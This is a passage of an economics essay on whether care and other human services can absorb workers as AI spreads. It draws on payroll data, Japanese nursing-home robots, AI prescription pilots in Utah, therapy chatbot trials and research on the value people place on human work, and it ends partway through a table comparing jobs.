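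| Industry | Jobs | Change over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 24.0 million | +470,500 |
| Professional and business services | 22.6 million | +197,000 |
| Manufacturing | 12.7 million | +104,000 |
| Construction | 8.4 million | +93,000 |
| Leisure and hospitality | 16.9 million | −14,000 |
| Financial activities | 9.1 million | −103,000 |
| Information | 2.7 million | −109,000 |

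Health care and social assistance grew by 2%, about four times as fast as total payrolls, and supplied more than half of the country's new jobs. Growth slowed at the end of this period. Vaidya (2026), in *Healthcare job growth slows amid sluggish economy*, reports that health care alone added 17,000 jobs in November, down from almost 42,000 in October and below the monthly average of about 30,000. Total payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, so health care still did better than the rest of the economy.

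The contrast was even greater in 2025, when health care added 387,000 jobs and social assistance added 299,000, while total payrolls grew by only 116,000. All other industries combined therefore lost about 570,000 jobs. *A "Balancing Act" in Which One Sector Did All the Balancing* (2026), on the blog Bureaucracy Times, quotes the official figures for health care, social assistance and total payrolls.

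Services for elderly and disabled people, which include much of home care, accounted for 281,000 of the new jobs. The data for this industry are unusually uncertain. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found errors in employers' tax records, so it set its estimate of the industry's employment about 83,000 higher than those records showed.

### Ageing, public money and productivity

Three things determine how many people work in care:

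jobs = people who need care × amount of paid care each receives ÷ amount of care each worker provides

Ageing increases the number of people who need care. Public funding largely determines how much paid care they receive, and productivity determines how many workers are needed to provide that care.

Ageing is the most predictable of the three. People aged 65 or over made up 15% of the American population in 2016, and the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) expects this share to reach 21% in 2030. That is growth of about 2.4% a year, slightly faster than care jobs grew in the past year. But younger people use hospitals too, so ageing alone would probably produce slower job growth than this. The euro area is also ageing, and Haver Analytics found weaker growth in care employment there. Part of the recent growth elsewhere may come from treating patients whose care the pandemic delayed.

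Old people's need for care creates jobs only if someone pays for that care. The average American turning 65 will eventually need long-term care costing about $130,000, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center estimate that Axios quotes. At $25 an hour, that would pay for 20 hours a week for five years. Only about 3% of Americans over 50 have long-term care insurance. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, helps pay for this care only after people have used up most of their savings.

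Bureaucracy Times infers that public money explains a meaningful share of the growth in home care. Medicaid accounts for more than 44% of spending on long-term care, and to relieve staff shortages, 48 states have raised what they pay for home care. The blog acknowledges that none of its sources measured this share. It cites a Boston College working paper that found the care workforce had not grown in step with Medicaid funding. Some of the money may have raised the pay of existing workers instead of creating new jobs.

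The funding is now likely to shrink. A 2025 law cuts federal Medicaid spending by an estimated $911 billion over ten years. In July 2026 the campaign group Caring Across Generations counted at least 18 states that had proposed or made cuts to home care, or were otherwise endangering access to care (*Federal Cuts State Choices and the Future of Aging and Disability Care*, 2026). Paid care may not grow in those states, even though the number of old people will keep rising.

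Slow productivity growth doesn't create any need for care. It means that when the need grows, the number of workers has to grow almost as fast. In Britain, health care productivity was still below its pre-pandemic level in 2025 despite larger budgets, according to Haver Analytics, so some of the additional staff were making up for lower output per worker. (Statisticians find this hard to measure, since patients don't pay a price for most public treatment.)

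AI could end the growth in care jobs, even if it can't do any of those jobs itself, by increasing the amount of care each worker provides. If the number of people needing care and the amount of care each worker provides both grow by 2% a year, employment stops growing unless each person receives more care than before.

### Why pay stays low when workers are scarce

A shortage of workers normally raises their pay. An employer who can't find staff offers higher wages and charges customers more to cover them. In much of the care sector, the government sets the price, so the employer can't charge more:

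highest affordable wage = price per hour − other costs per hour

Brookings (2026) put the cost of home care at $25 an hour, roughly midway between what Medicaid and private clients pay for a personal care aide. Suppose Medicaid pays an agency $22 an hour and the agency spends $6 on insurance, travel and scheduling. It then can't pay an aide more than $16, even if 50 clients are waiting. If a nearby warehouse raises its pay to $19, some aides will leave and the waiting list will get longer.

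Baumol expected such losses to force wages up eventually, but a care agency can't raise wages until the government raises the price it pays for care. The government may be slow to do so because it would have to fund the increase.

In Japan, where the government sets standard prices for nursing homes, care workers' pay has been low despite a shortage of workers. In 2017 they earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7% above the average minimum wage, although care had about twice as many job offers per applicant as the economy as a whole. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and cites an official forecast that Japan will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Price controls probably aren't the only reason for the low pay, since care work also requires less training than nursing.

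Whether AI could help employers raise wages depends on what the government pays for. A nursing home that receives a fixed amount per resident keeps any money it saves by using AI and could pass some of it on to staff. A home care agency that bills by the hour loses income if its aides need fewer hours. It gains only if AI reduces work it can't bill for, such as scheduling.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

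Japan has also subsidised robots for its nursing homes, so it offers the best evidence on how they affect care jobs. Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 homes in 2017, and 26% of them had at least one robot. The most common type monitored residents and alerted staff when someone got out of bed or fell. Others helped staff lift people, helped residents move around or kept them company.

Japanese nursing homes with robots had 3 to 8% more staff than similar homes without them. This comparison could be misleading, since a home may buy a robot because it can't find staff. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences between prefectures, some of which planned to subsidise far more robots per nursing home than others. If these plans affected staffing only through the robots, the differences can be used to estimate the robots' effect on staffing.

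By this method, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. The whole increase was in part-time and temporary jobs. The estimated effect on regular staff was negative, though not distinguishable from zero.

The finding that robots didn't reduce staff is more believable than the size of the estimated increase. The estimates imply about 20 extra staff in an average home of 80, while the subsidy was typically no more than about $1,000 per robot. The data also count people, not hours, so if a home replaces one full-time nurse with two part-time nurses, employment rises but residents get no more nursing.

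*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, used later data, from surveys of homes in 2020 and 2022, and found a much smaller increase. Doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7, was associated with 3% more care staff, or about 1.2 people per home, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. Fewer workers left their jobs, and those who stayed shifted their effort towards tasks that benefit from human contact.

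The quality of care also seems to have improved in most respects. Residents of homes that adopted more robots had fewer bed sores, and staff restrained them less often. But mobility robots, which help residents with physical activities, were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents attempted more than they safely could. Robots may not have caused any of these differences, since well-managed homes may be quicker to buy robots and also better at preventing bed sores.

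These homes were short of staff, and a third of those in the 2017 study had trouble retaining workers. A robot that made the work less exhausting could help them fill posts that would otherwise stay empty. Where applicants are plentiful, the same robot might let a home hire fewer people. Japan's staffing rules wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because they require only one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and the long-stay homes in the study had one for every 1.2.

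### Software that writes the notes

Many clinicians now use software that listens to their conversations with patients and drafts the record, which the clinician checks and corrects. Pennic (2026), in *Utah Becomes First State to Approve AI System for Prescription Renewals*, puts adoption at 79%. The share of clinicians who use it could be lower, because a hospital can buy the software for only some of its staff.

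The effect of shorter paperwork on jobs depends on how working days are organised. A therapist might see six clients a day and spend 15 minutes on notes after each. If software reduces this to five minutes, she saves an hour and can see a seventh client.

If 12 nurses on a hospital ward each save an hour of record-keeping in a 12-hour shift, together they save the equivalent of one nurse's shift. But the ward may still need all 12 when several patients call for help at once. The saved time is more likely to go to patients, or to breaks the nurses used to miss, than to allow a smaller staff. A home care aide saves very little time because the log of a home visit is short.

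### Prescriptions without a doctor

Most American states have laws that assume a licensed human writes every prescription, according to the law firm Quarles in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Some states have passed new laws to keep it that way. Utah has gone the other way. It can adjust how a rule applies to a company for a limited test period, though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says this isn't an endorsement of the company's product.

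One such test began in December 2025 with the start-up Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 190 common drugs. A human doctor must issue the first prescription, and the list excludes painkillers, injections and ADHD drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

In October 2026 a second test went further. An AI from Nolla Health can now issue first prescriptions for acne to adults in Utah, at a price that starts at $4.99 a month, as reported by Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of supervision:

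- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- In a second stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- In the third stage, a physician reviews only a sample each week.

The AI chooses from a fixed set of topical treatments and doesn't treat severe acne. The pilot ends in October 2027.

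One physician can supervise far more patients in the last stage than in the first. In the first stage, she makes every final decision. By the last, her work doesn't grow as more patients sign up if the weekly sample stays the same size.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. If the rate were exactly 96% among 10,000 patients, clinicians would disagree with 400 prescriptions, and a weekly sample would catch only some of them. Most of the 400 would probably do little harm, because the AI can't prescribe anything stronger than a cream or gel and doctors also disagree with each other about acne. The same rate would be much more worrying for heart drugs.

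Utah also can't settle every legal question by itself. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the system counts as a medical device that needs federal approval. It is unclear who pays if a patient is harmed. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible, but in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says courts haven't yet decided whether an AI company bears the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

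Nolla hopes that its system will leave dermatologists more time for complicated cases, such as patients at risk of skin cancer. Some of its users would not otherwise have seen a doctor, so a prescription from the AI doesn't always replace a visit.

### Therapy chatbots

A therapist's work is more exposed to AI than a dermatologist's because therapy doesn't require a physical examination. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a chatbot, on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Its developers at Dartmouth College trained it on examples of evidence-based psychotherapy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use Therabot or wait for access.

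Among Therabot's users, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, symptoms of anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These figures measure change from the start of the trial, and some users would have improved without treatment. Users also improved more than the waiting group, which is a fairer comparison.

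The trial compared Therabot with no treatment, so it doesn't show whether a therapist would have helped more. The researchers also recruited participants through ads on Meta's platforms, which probably attracted people willing to confide in a chatbot.

Many patients can't realistically see a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped lead the trial, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that nothing replaces care in person, but that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A chatbot could treat many of these patients without taking clients from therapists.

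Therapy chatbots might also create some new work for therapists. The researchers warn that these chatbots can be dangerous in a mental health crisis if no clinician is supervising. But a clinician who steps in only when something goes wrong can look after far more people than one who holds every session, so supervision would make up for only a fraction of any work therapists lost to chatbots.

### The same words from a person or a machine

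Clients may still want a therapist even if a chatbot gives equally good replies. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025) tested this in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants received empathetic replies written by AI, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them.

People found AI-written replies more empathetic and supportive if they thought a human had written them. In the published version, this effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feelings and care, and people rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected its author had used AI. A therapist who lets AI draft messages to clients might save time, but the clients might value the messages less.

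Participants also consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. The Jerusalem Post reported that some would rather wait days for a human reply than get an immediate one from a chatbot. These choices concerned short written exchanges. A real patient may have to wait months and pay for every session, which is a much harder test of the preference.

In experiments reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 participants got to know a partner by text through increasingly personal questions. In the emotional conversations, participants felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one, but only if the researchers had labelled the AI as human.

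A company could exploit this by hiding that its therapist is a chatbot. Rules that require disclosure therefore give human therapists some protection, even though they don't forbid AI therapy.

An AI label matters less if the aim is to reduce symptoms. Therabot's users improved even though they knew they were talking to software. People can benefit from a chatbot even if they would prefer a human, so it matters who chooses the treatment. A client who pays for her own therapy may insist on a person, while an insurer might cover only the chatbot if it relieves depression well enough.

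### Technology, preference and rules

Technical limits protect mainly the physical part of care from automation. If robots could wash and lift people safely, the rules on prescribing would not stop a home-care agency from using them, though people's preferences might slow adoption. According to research that Eggleston and colleagues review, nursing staff welcome robots for heavy lifting but worry about letting them feed or bathe people. Some clients, however, might find a machine less embarrassing than a stranger.

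Watching over people is much less protected from automation. In a Japanese government survey, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced their visits to residents' rooms. Night shifts could therefore shrink, but only to the number of staff needed to respond when residents fall. Paperwork is even less protected, because software can draft it for a nurse to sign, as it can for an auditor.

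Rules do the most to protect clinicians from automation in routine decisions, such as renewing a prescription, where AI may already be good enough to work with little supervision. A legislature could remove this protection in a single vote. In more difficult cases, doctors and nurses also have to examine the patient and notice what nobody thought to ask about, so AI can't yet replace some of their judgement.

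Whether people get emotional support from a human depends mostly on their preference, which protects a therapist's job only if clients can get an appointment and someone will pay for it. A home care aide's job is much safer from AI, but the aide has less control over whether it continues to exist. If a state pays for fewer hours of home care, agencies will need fewer aides even though no machine can do their work.

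## Whether spending will shift to services people want from a human

Private spending could support human services where public money runs short. If AI makes tax returns, insurance claims and phone support cheaper, households will have money left over, and they might spend it on physiotherapy, tutoring or restaurant meals. Baumol's two-sector model can't show whether they would without a third sector, because it treats every service as equally resistant to machines.

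### Splitting services in two

Suppose 10% of workers produce goods, 40% provide services a machine could deliver (such as bookkeeping and phone support), and 50% provide services that still need a person (such as nursing and waiting tables). As in Baumol's model, wages are the only cost and all sectors pay the same wage, so each group's share of spending equals its share of workers.

Now AI doubles the productivity of the middle group, and its price halves relative to everything else. If a group's relative price is multiplied by *p* and *s* is the elasticity of substitution between any two groups, then

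new share = old share × p¹⁻ˢ ÷ (sum of this product over all three groups)

When *s* is 0.5, the middle group's 40 becomes 40 × √0.5, or about 28.3, while the other two stay at 10 and 50. The total is now 88.3, so human services have 50/88.3 of the workers, or about 57%, and the middle group has 32%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Goods | Machine-deliverable services | Human services | Change in output of human services |
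|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 32% | 57% | up 13% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% | none |
| 2 | 7% | 57% | 36% | down 29% |

An elasticity of 2 reverses the result. The cheaper services attract so many customers that employment in the middle group grows even though each worker gets twice as much done, and human services lose more than a quarter of their workers. This could happen if, for example, most people who now see a therapist switched to chatbots that a few clinicians supervise.

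Using one elasticity for all spending hides the fact that few people would replace a haircut with a manufactured good, but many might replace an accountant with software. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, therefore divided American services into those with fast and those with slow productivity growth. They fitted their model to data from the late 1940s to 2019 and found that people don't readily switch between goods and services but do switch between the two kinds of services.

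In the example, that pattern is bad for human services. If the elasticity is 0.5 between goods and services but 2 between the two kinds of services, human services end up with 34% of workers, slightly fewer than if the elasticity were 2 throughout.

Duernecker and colleagues also found that the slow-growing services were luxuries, meaning that richer people spend a larger share of their income on them. Even so, in their model, if productivity in these services grows too slowly, households switch away so strongly that the services' share of the economy eventually falls to zero. The result may not carry over to AI, because the study sorted industries by measured productivity growth, not by whether customers want a person. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the 0.5 that fits goods and services also fits human and AI tutors.

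### If AI replaces the middle group

Doubling productivity leaves some people working in the middle group. Suppose instead that AI replaces all of them and the same services sell for half the old price. With *s* at 0.5, these services still account for 32% of all spending, but the money goes to the owners of the AI, so wages fall from 100% of income to 68%. With *s* at 2, wages fall to 43%.

Everyone who still has a job then works in goods or human services. Human services would employ 83% of them with either elasticity, so by this measure the sector would look like a large refuge. But four in ten workers would have had to change sector for this to happen. They could even be better off, since their wages would buy twice as many machine-delivered services as before.

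All of this assumes that the owners of the AI spend their income the way workers do. If they save it or spend it elsewhere, less of it pays for nurses and waiters, and either wages or employment has to fall.

### The argument for a relational sector

The economist Alex Imas expects human services to grow even if machines can produce nearly everything. In *What will be scarce?*, published in April 2026, he argues that spending will shift to what he calls the relational sector, where the human who does the work is part of what the customer is paying for. (A month later, The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had appointed him its "Director of AGI Economics".) His argument has three premises:

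1. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on human service.
2. They value the human involvement itself, not only the result.
3. AI can't supply that involvement, however capable it becomes.

The first premise adds an income effect that the three-sector example leaves out, and the other two imply that the elasticity between human and machine services is low. Imas expects relational work to remain a substantial part of a rich economy, but he doesn't claim that labour will keep its present share of national income.

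### Spending by rich and poor households

The first premise has the best evidence. *What will be scarce?* cites a 2022 government survey in which the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall. The gap was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) uses data on all consumer spending and finds that higher-income households spend relatively more on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce. Growth should therefore raise labour's share of income, although Hubmer found that changes in technology have pushed it down.

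This spending may have helped low-paid workers. In a model by Comin and Mestieri, rising incomes account for 64% of the growth in low-skill occupations' share of American employment between 1980 and 2016, and 90% of the growth in their share of wages.

However, a service that takes a lot of labour isn't necessarily one people want from a human. Rich households buy more legal and tax advice, but many might be happy to get it from software. Imas says the more relational categories of spending employ nearly 50 million Americans, but a category such as education includes payroll clerks as well as teachers.

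What rich people buy today may also be a poor guide to what people will buy in the future. A commenter on the essay, apparently Philip Trammell, an economist whose work Imas discusses, points out that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they spend close to nothing on human performers, probably because inventors kept coming up with other things to buy, such as cars and games consoles.

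This is a serious objection, because AI will probably speed up the invention of new products. Imas's income effect describes what people do with more money when the choice of products stays the same. Comin and colleagues' finding about rising incomes doesn't settle the question either, since their "services" include many that need little human contact.

### The value of human origin

Imas's evidence for the second premise comes mainly from experiments on exclusivity. In work with Kristof Madarasz, he found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group of others couldn't have it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't offering more to show off.

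He and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had reportedly contributed. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to the value of AI-generated work. Imas thinks the increase was smaller for AI-generated work because buyers feel that a machine could always make another copy.

These percentages measure the value added by exclusivity, so they don't show how much people will pay for human origin alone. But the experiment also found that "trace amounts of AI involvement" were enough to reduce the value of a work substantially, as quoted in The Irish Times. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* describes earlier research in which people devalued art labelled as AI-made even when they said they couldn't distinguish it from human work.

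A newer experiment found no such preference. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design simple computer games with help from an AI coding agent, and had an AI design others by itself. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, buyers stated how much of their own money they would pay to play each game for at least a minute.

In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those made by people. Professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators also lost to the AI, although it had only one attempt at each game and couldn't test the result. Before seeing its idea, the professionals expected to beat it by 17 cents.

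Only some buyers saw labels saying whether a human or an AI had designed each game. If people valued human origin, the labels should have reduced the AI's lead. That lead was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

The two experiments can be reconciled. Every "human" game was built by an AI coding agent, and buyers who saw labels knew this. If a little AI involvement is enough to make a print less valuable to people, these games had already lost that value, and a human designer couldn't restore it. People may also care less about who made a game they play for a minute than about who made a picture they hang on the wall. Conlon and Schwardmann add that buyers might have paid more if they had known the designer personally.

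Many future products will be like these games, made by a person who uses AI for much of the work. If buyers treat these products as AI products, only the few people who avoid AI altogether will earn the human premium.

Imas uses Starbucks as a business example. The company automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay. This shows that a company can lose customers by treating a café as only a place to get coffee, but ceramic cups and better seats are not human service.

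### From art to care

Exclusivity explains the demand for art much better than the demand for care. A collector may want a print because nobody else has it, but a patient doesn't want a nurse any less when other patients have one.

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) distinguishes several reasons for paying a human. In therapy or tutoring, people want another person's attention. When they buy handmade pottery, they want an object made by a person. From a doctor or lawyer, they also want someone answerable for mistakes. Experiments with art prints test only the reason that applies to pottery, so nurses could be better or worse protected from automation than artists.

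A survey suggests that people are more reluctant to hand over care to AI than many other tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 tasks it could do for them. They were more willing to automate communication and travel than physical health, mental health or professional work. This fits the preference for human empathy in the experiments with AI-written replies.

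But the survey is weak evidence about jobs. Many of the tasks, such as finding a recipe, are ones people do for themselves, and someone who won't let AI do them may not want to pay a professional either. Participants often liked the idea of AI doing most of a task while a person kept the final say, but that person could be the customer. They were also more willing to automate a task if they expected to save money, so the preference for humans depends partly on price.

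### Whether AI can supply human involvement

If customers are paying for a human to do the work, the third premise is true by definition, because a machine can give a violin lesson but can't be a human teacher.

In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI will also remain worse at some of this work. Wong argues that AI learns from records, but some skills come from living through a situation and leave no complete record. For example, a teacher learns to notice when a pupil has stopped trying, and a doctor learns how to give bad news by doing it many times. Cheaper computing wouldn't help, because the data doesn't exist. Wong predicts that as AI makes everything else cheaper, the Baumol effect will raise the pay of people with these skills.

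One of Wong's examples is IKEA, which introduced a chatbot called Billie in 2021. Within two years it was resolving about 47% of customers' enquiries. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants instead of cutting staff, and the new service brought in about €1.3 billion.

The example is encouraging for the workers but doesn't show that AI can't do the new job. The consultations are remote and mostly involve talking and looking at plans, and AI has improved a lot since 2023. Wong also cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 did worse than colleagues without it on a task that combined company data with an interview, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

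Wong's own data raise a further doubt. They include an index of how much each of 746 occupations involves caring for, persuading and working with people. Customer service representatives fall on the more relational side, along with nurses and primary school teachers, yet companies are employing fewer representatives. Dealing with people evidently doesn't protect a job unless customers care that a person does it.

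### Live music and table service

The economist Adam Ozimek makes a more historical case in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, published by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank. He looks at jobs that could have been automated long ago. The phonograph dates from 1877 and the player piano from 1895, yet hotels and bars still pay pianists, and bad bands still play in bars even though recordings of the best ones cost almost nothing. More than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850.

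A reader commenting on the essay points out that the country's population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times. There are now little more than half as many musicians per head as in 1900. Music shows that a human service can survive more than a century of competition from machines. But if all human services followed the same path, they would employ a shrinking share of the population and couldn't take in workers from other sectors.

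Ozimek's other main example is waiters. Tablets that let diners order and pay at the table reached 125 Chili's restaurants in 2013 and thousands of restaurants since, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to fall by only 1% in a decade. Tablets can't carry food to the table, however, so the job isn't fully automated even "on paper", as EIG describes it. Expensive restaurants offer better evidence that diners want human service, because they are the least likely to use tablets and often have extra staff to pull out chairs or advise on wine.

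He also cites the 67,500 remaining travel agents as a sign of demand for the human touch, but the trade has lost most of its jobs.

Ozimek concedes that machines can replace people if they are cheap or good enough, as they replaced most furniture makers. Musicians who accompanied silent films lost their work soon after sound arrived in 1927, despite an expensive campaign against "canned music". Audiences got used to recorded sound, and they could get used to AI too. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task were more willing to automate it, although they may have tried it because they were already willing.

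### Who can afford human service

The benefits of automation might go to a small group of people. The Irish Times warns that many workers could then compete to please a few rich customers, a much less attractive prospect than everyone buying from each other's craft stalls.

Concentrating income among the rich may or may not reduce demand for human services. If Hubmer is right, rich households devote a larger share of their spending to labour-intensive services than poor ones do. But they also save more. Suppose a typical household spends all of an extra dollar, including 30 cents on human services. A rich household saves 40 cents and spends half of the remaining 60 on human services, which is also 30 cents. In this invented case, moving income to the rich leaves demand for human services unchanged. If the rich saved more than 40 cents, demand would fall.

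Imas replies that rich people won't run out of things to want, because they compare themselves with each other. A private chef is worth more to someone whose neighbours can't get one. But rich people can partly satisfy their desire for what others can't have by paying more for the same few people. For example, a famous chef can charge ten times as much without creating work for more chefs.

McGurk and Khachaturov argue that customers may pay a high premium for verified human work and still support few livelihoods. They also doubt that the premium would go to care workers, who have little bargaining power. Where governments set the price of care, patients' preference for humans can't raise wages much.

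Ozimek proposes redistribution, which he argues an economy made much richer by AI could afford. He favours a wage subsidy, in which the government tops up low pay. This would make human service cheaper to provide and raise the pay of the workers who provide it. It would work only if customers already want some human work, and only if governments are willing to pay for the subsidy, which several readers of his and Imas's essays doubt.

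### When buyers can't tell

A preference for human work helps workers only if customers can tell which work is human. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, buyers who saw no labels put the chance that a human had designed a game at 58% for the human-designed games and 59% for the AI-designed ones. The Irish Times describes a study of written messages in which people thought much less of a sender who admitted using AI, but showed no suspicion when nobody mentioned AI.

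If customers can't tell human work from AI work, dishonest sellers can drive out honest ones. Suppose a customer would pay $100 for a human illustration and $40 for an AI one. If half the illustrations sold as human-made were made by AI, she should pay no more than $70. An illustrator who needs $80 to cover her time will stop selling, so the share of fakes rises and the price customers will pay falls further.

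Some illustrators now film themselves at work to prove that they did it. McGurk and Khachaturov propose certificates that record what a person contributed, because software can't reliably tell from the finished product whether AI was used. They warn that such checks could turn into constant surveillance of workers, and that platforms that control the certificates could keep the premium for human work.

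Customers can see that a waiter or a masseur is human, so they don't need a certificate. Proving that a human did the work is mostly a problem for services that customers receive through a screen, such as illustration, writing and therapy by text message. AI can also do these jobs most easily, so the workers who most need customers to prefer humans are in the jobs where that preference is hardest to enforce.

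### How automation can shrink local incomes

Customers who want human service and can recognise it may still stop buying it if they lose their jobs. A personal trainer in a city full of law and accounting firms depends on those firms' payrolls. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) model how automation at such firms can reduce demand for everyone else's work. The title refers to an older theory in which factories become profitable if many open together, because their workers buy each other's products.

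Every firm in the model already uses AI. Each one chooses between keeping a team of specialists who work with it and letting it do much of the team's work. A firm with a team provides a better service and can charge more, so AI fees take a smaller part of each dollar of sales. But it has to pay salaries even when business is slow. If the owners live outside the region and spend their profits there,

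sales per firm = demand from outside the region + μ × local wages per firm

where μ is the share of their wages that workers spend on local services. A firm gains from keeping its full team if

κ × sales > wages saved by automating

where κ is the extra share of each dollar that the firm keeps after paying for AI.

In an invented example, outside clients spend $2 million a year per firm, workers spend half their wages locally, and a full team's wages total $1 million. Automation cuts those wages by 70%. After AI fees, a firm with a team keeps 80% of its sales and an automated firm keeps 50%, so κ is 0.3.

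| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per firm | $2.50 million | $2.15 million |
| Profit with a full team | $1.00 million | $0.72 million |
| Profit if automated | $0.95 million | $0.78 million |

A firm does best by doing what the other firms do, whether they keep their teams or automate. Either situation can therefore last, although every firm earns more when all keep their teams. Once they have all automated, no firm can profitably rebuild its team alone, because the customers who would have bought the better service no longer have the wages to pay for it.

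Expectations can determine which situation a region ends up in. Firms reorganise at different times, and each has to guess what the market will be like until it can reorganise again. If owners expect local spending to shrink, they automate, which makes it shrink.

Lower wages make teams cheaper, which helps, but they also leave workers with less to spend. Banerjee and Wang find that the trap persists as long as wages don't respond too strongly to job losses. Local ownership doesn't remove the trap either, because the profits stay in the region but the fees still go to an AI company elsewhere.

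For the range where both situations are possible, they propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams. This would cost the government nothing and could stop once the teams were back. If AI gets better, a temporary scheme may no longer be enough. Suppose automated firms in the example keep 55% of their sales instead of 50%. Automating is then more profitable whatever the other firms do, and each firm ends up with a profit of $0.88 million instead of the $1 million they could all have had.

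The model is a warning about what could happen and contains no evidence that it has. It also leaves out the main benefit of automation, which is lower prices. It assumes that customers pay the same for a given quality of service whether or not firms automate, so households never get the savings that Imas expects them to spend on human service. If AI halved the price of legal advice, households would spend some of the savings at restaurants and gyms, which would offset part of the lost payroll.

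The fees that leave one city are income for another. A country with large AI companies could keep its total demand even if some of its cities lost theirs, and it could tax the winners to support the losers. The Philippines would have a harder time if its call centres automated, because both the fees and the profits might go abroad. Imas is optimistic mainly about rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the new jobs.

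## Whether the remaining service jobs can take in displaced office workers

A machinist who lost his job could look for work in a different sector, but a payroll clerk whose work AI takes over is already in the service sector. She would have to move to another kind of service, probably one that people provide in person.

In her 2026 essay *The Invisible Disruption*, Molly Kinder argues that AI could do to women without a degree what factory decline did to men without one. She expects many of these women to find new jobs that pay less, are harder on the body and have less predictable hours, and this worries her more than the prospect of them staying unemployed.

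The essay is about office and administrative support, which includes bookkeepers, receptionists, bank tellers and customer service representatives. Kinder counts nearly 19 million of these workers in the United States. Just under three-quarters are women, and just under 60% have only a high school diploma or a year of college.

### Three ways out of clerical work

Clerical work has been shrinking for half a century. Around 1970, nearly a third of working women had clerical jobs, and by 2023 the share had fallen by half. Kinder thinks this never became a crisis because women had three other places to go:

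1. They could move to office jobs that involved dealing with people, especially customer service, which grew from almost nothing in the 1950s to nearly 3 million jobs.
2. They could go to college and enter business, finance or management.
3. They could work in health care, in jobs from medical assistant to doctor.

AI now threatens customer service, where employment is already falling, and many of the professions that college leads to, where young workers are losing ground. Health care is still growing, but much of its work is badly paid, and Kinder doubts that one sector can take in all the displaced workers.

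The college route probably helped the next generation more than the displaced workers themselves. A typist of 50 rarely became an accountant, but her daughter could. *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, cites the economist Eliza Forsythe's research on earlier office automation. She found that college-educated women gained jobs without losing pay, while women who hadn't gone to college ended up in retail, hospitality and health care, often in physically demanding jobs with low pay. Kinder fears the same outcome, although the earlier shift happened slowly.

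### A bookkeeper, a cashier and a home care aide

Kinder compares a bookkeeper earning about $49,000 a year with a cashier earning about $32,000, and says home care is much like the cashier's job. Newer official data support most of this comparison. The pay figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), and most of the working conditions come from the Bureau's profiles of *Cashiers* and *Personal care aides*. The physical demands in the bookkeeper's column are averages for all office and administrative workers.

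| | Bookkeeper | Cashier | Home care aide |
|---|---|---|---|
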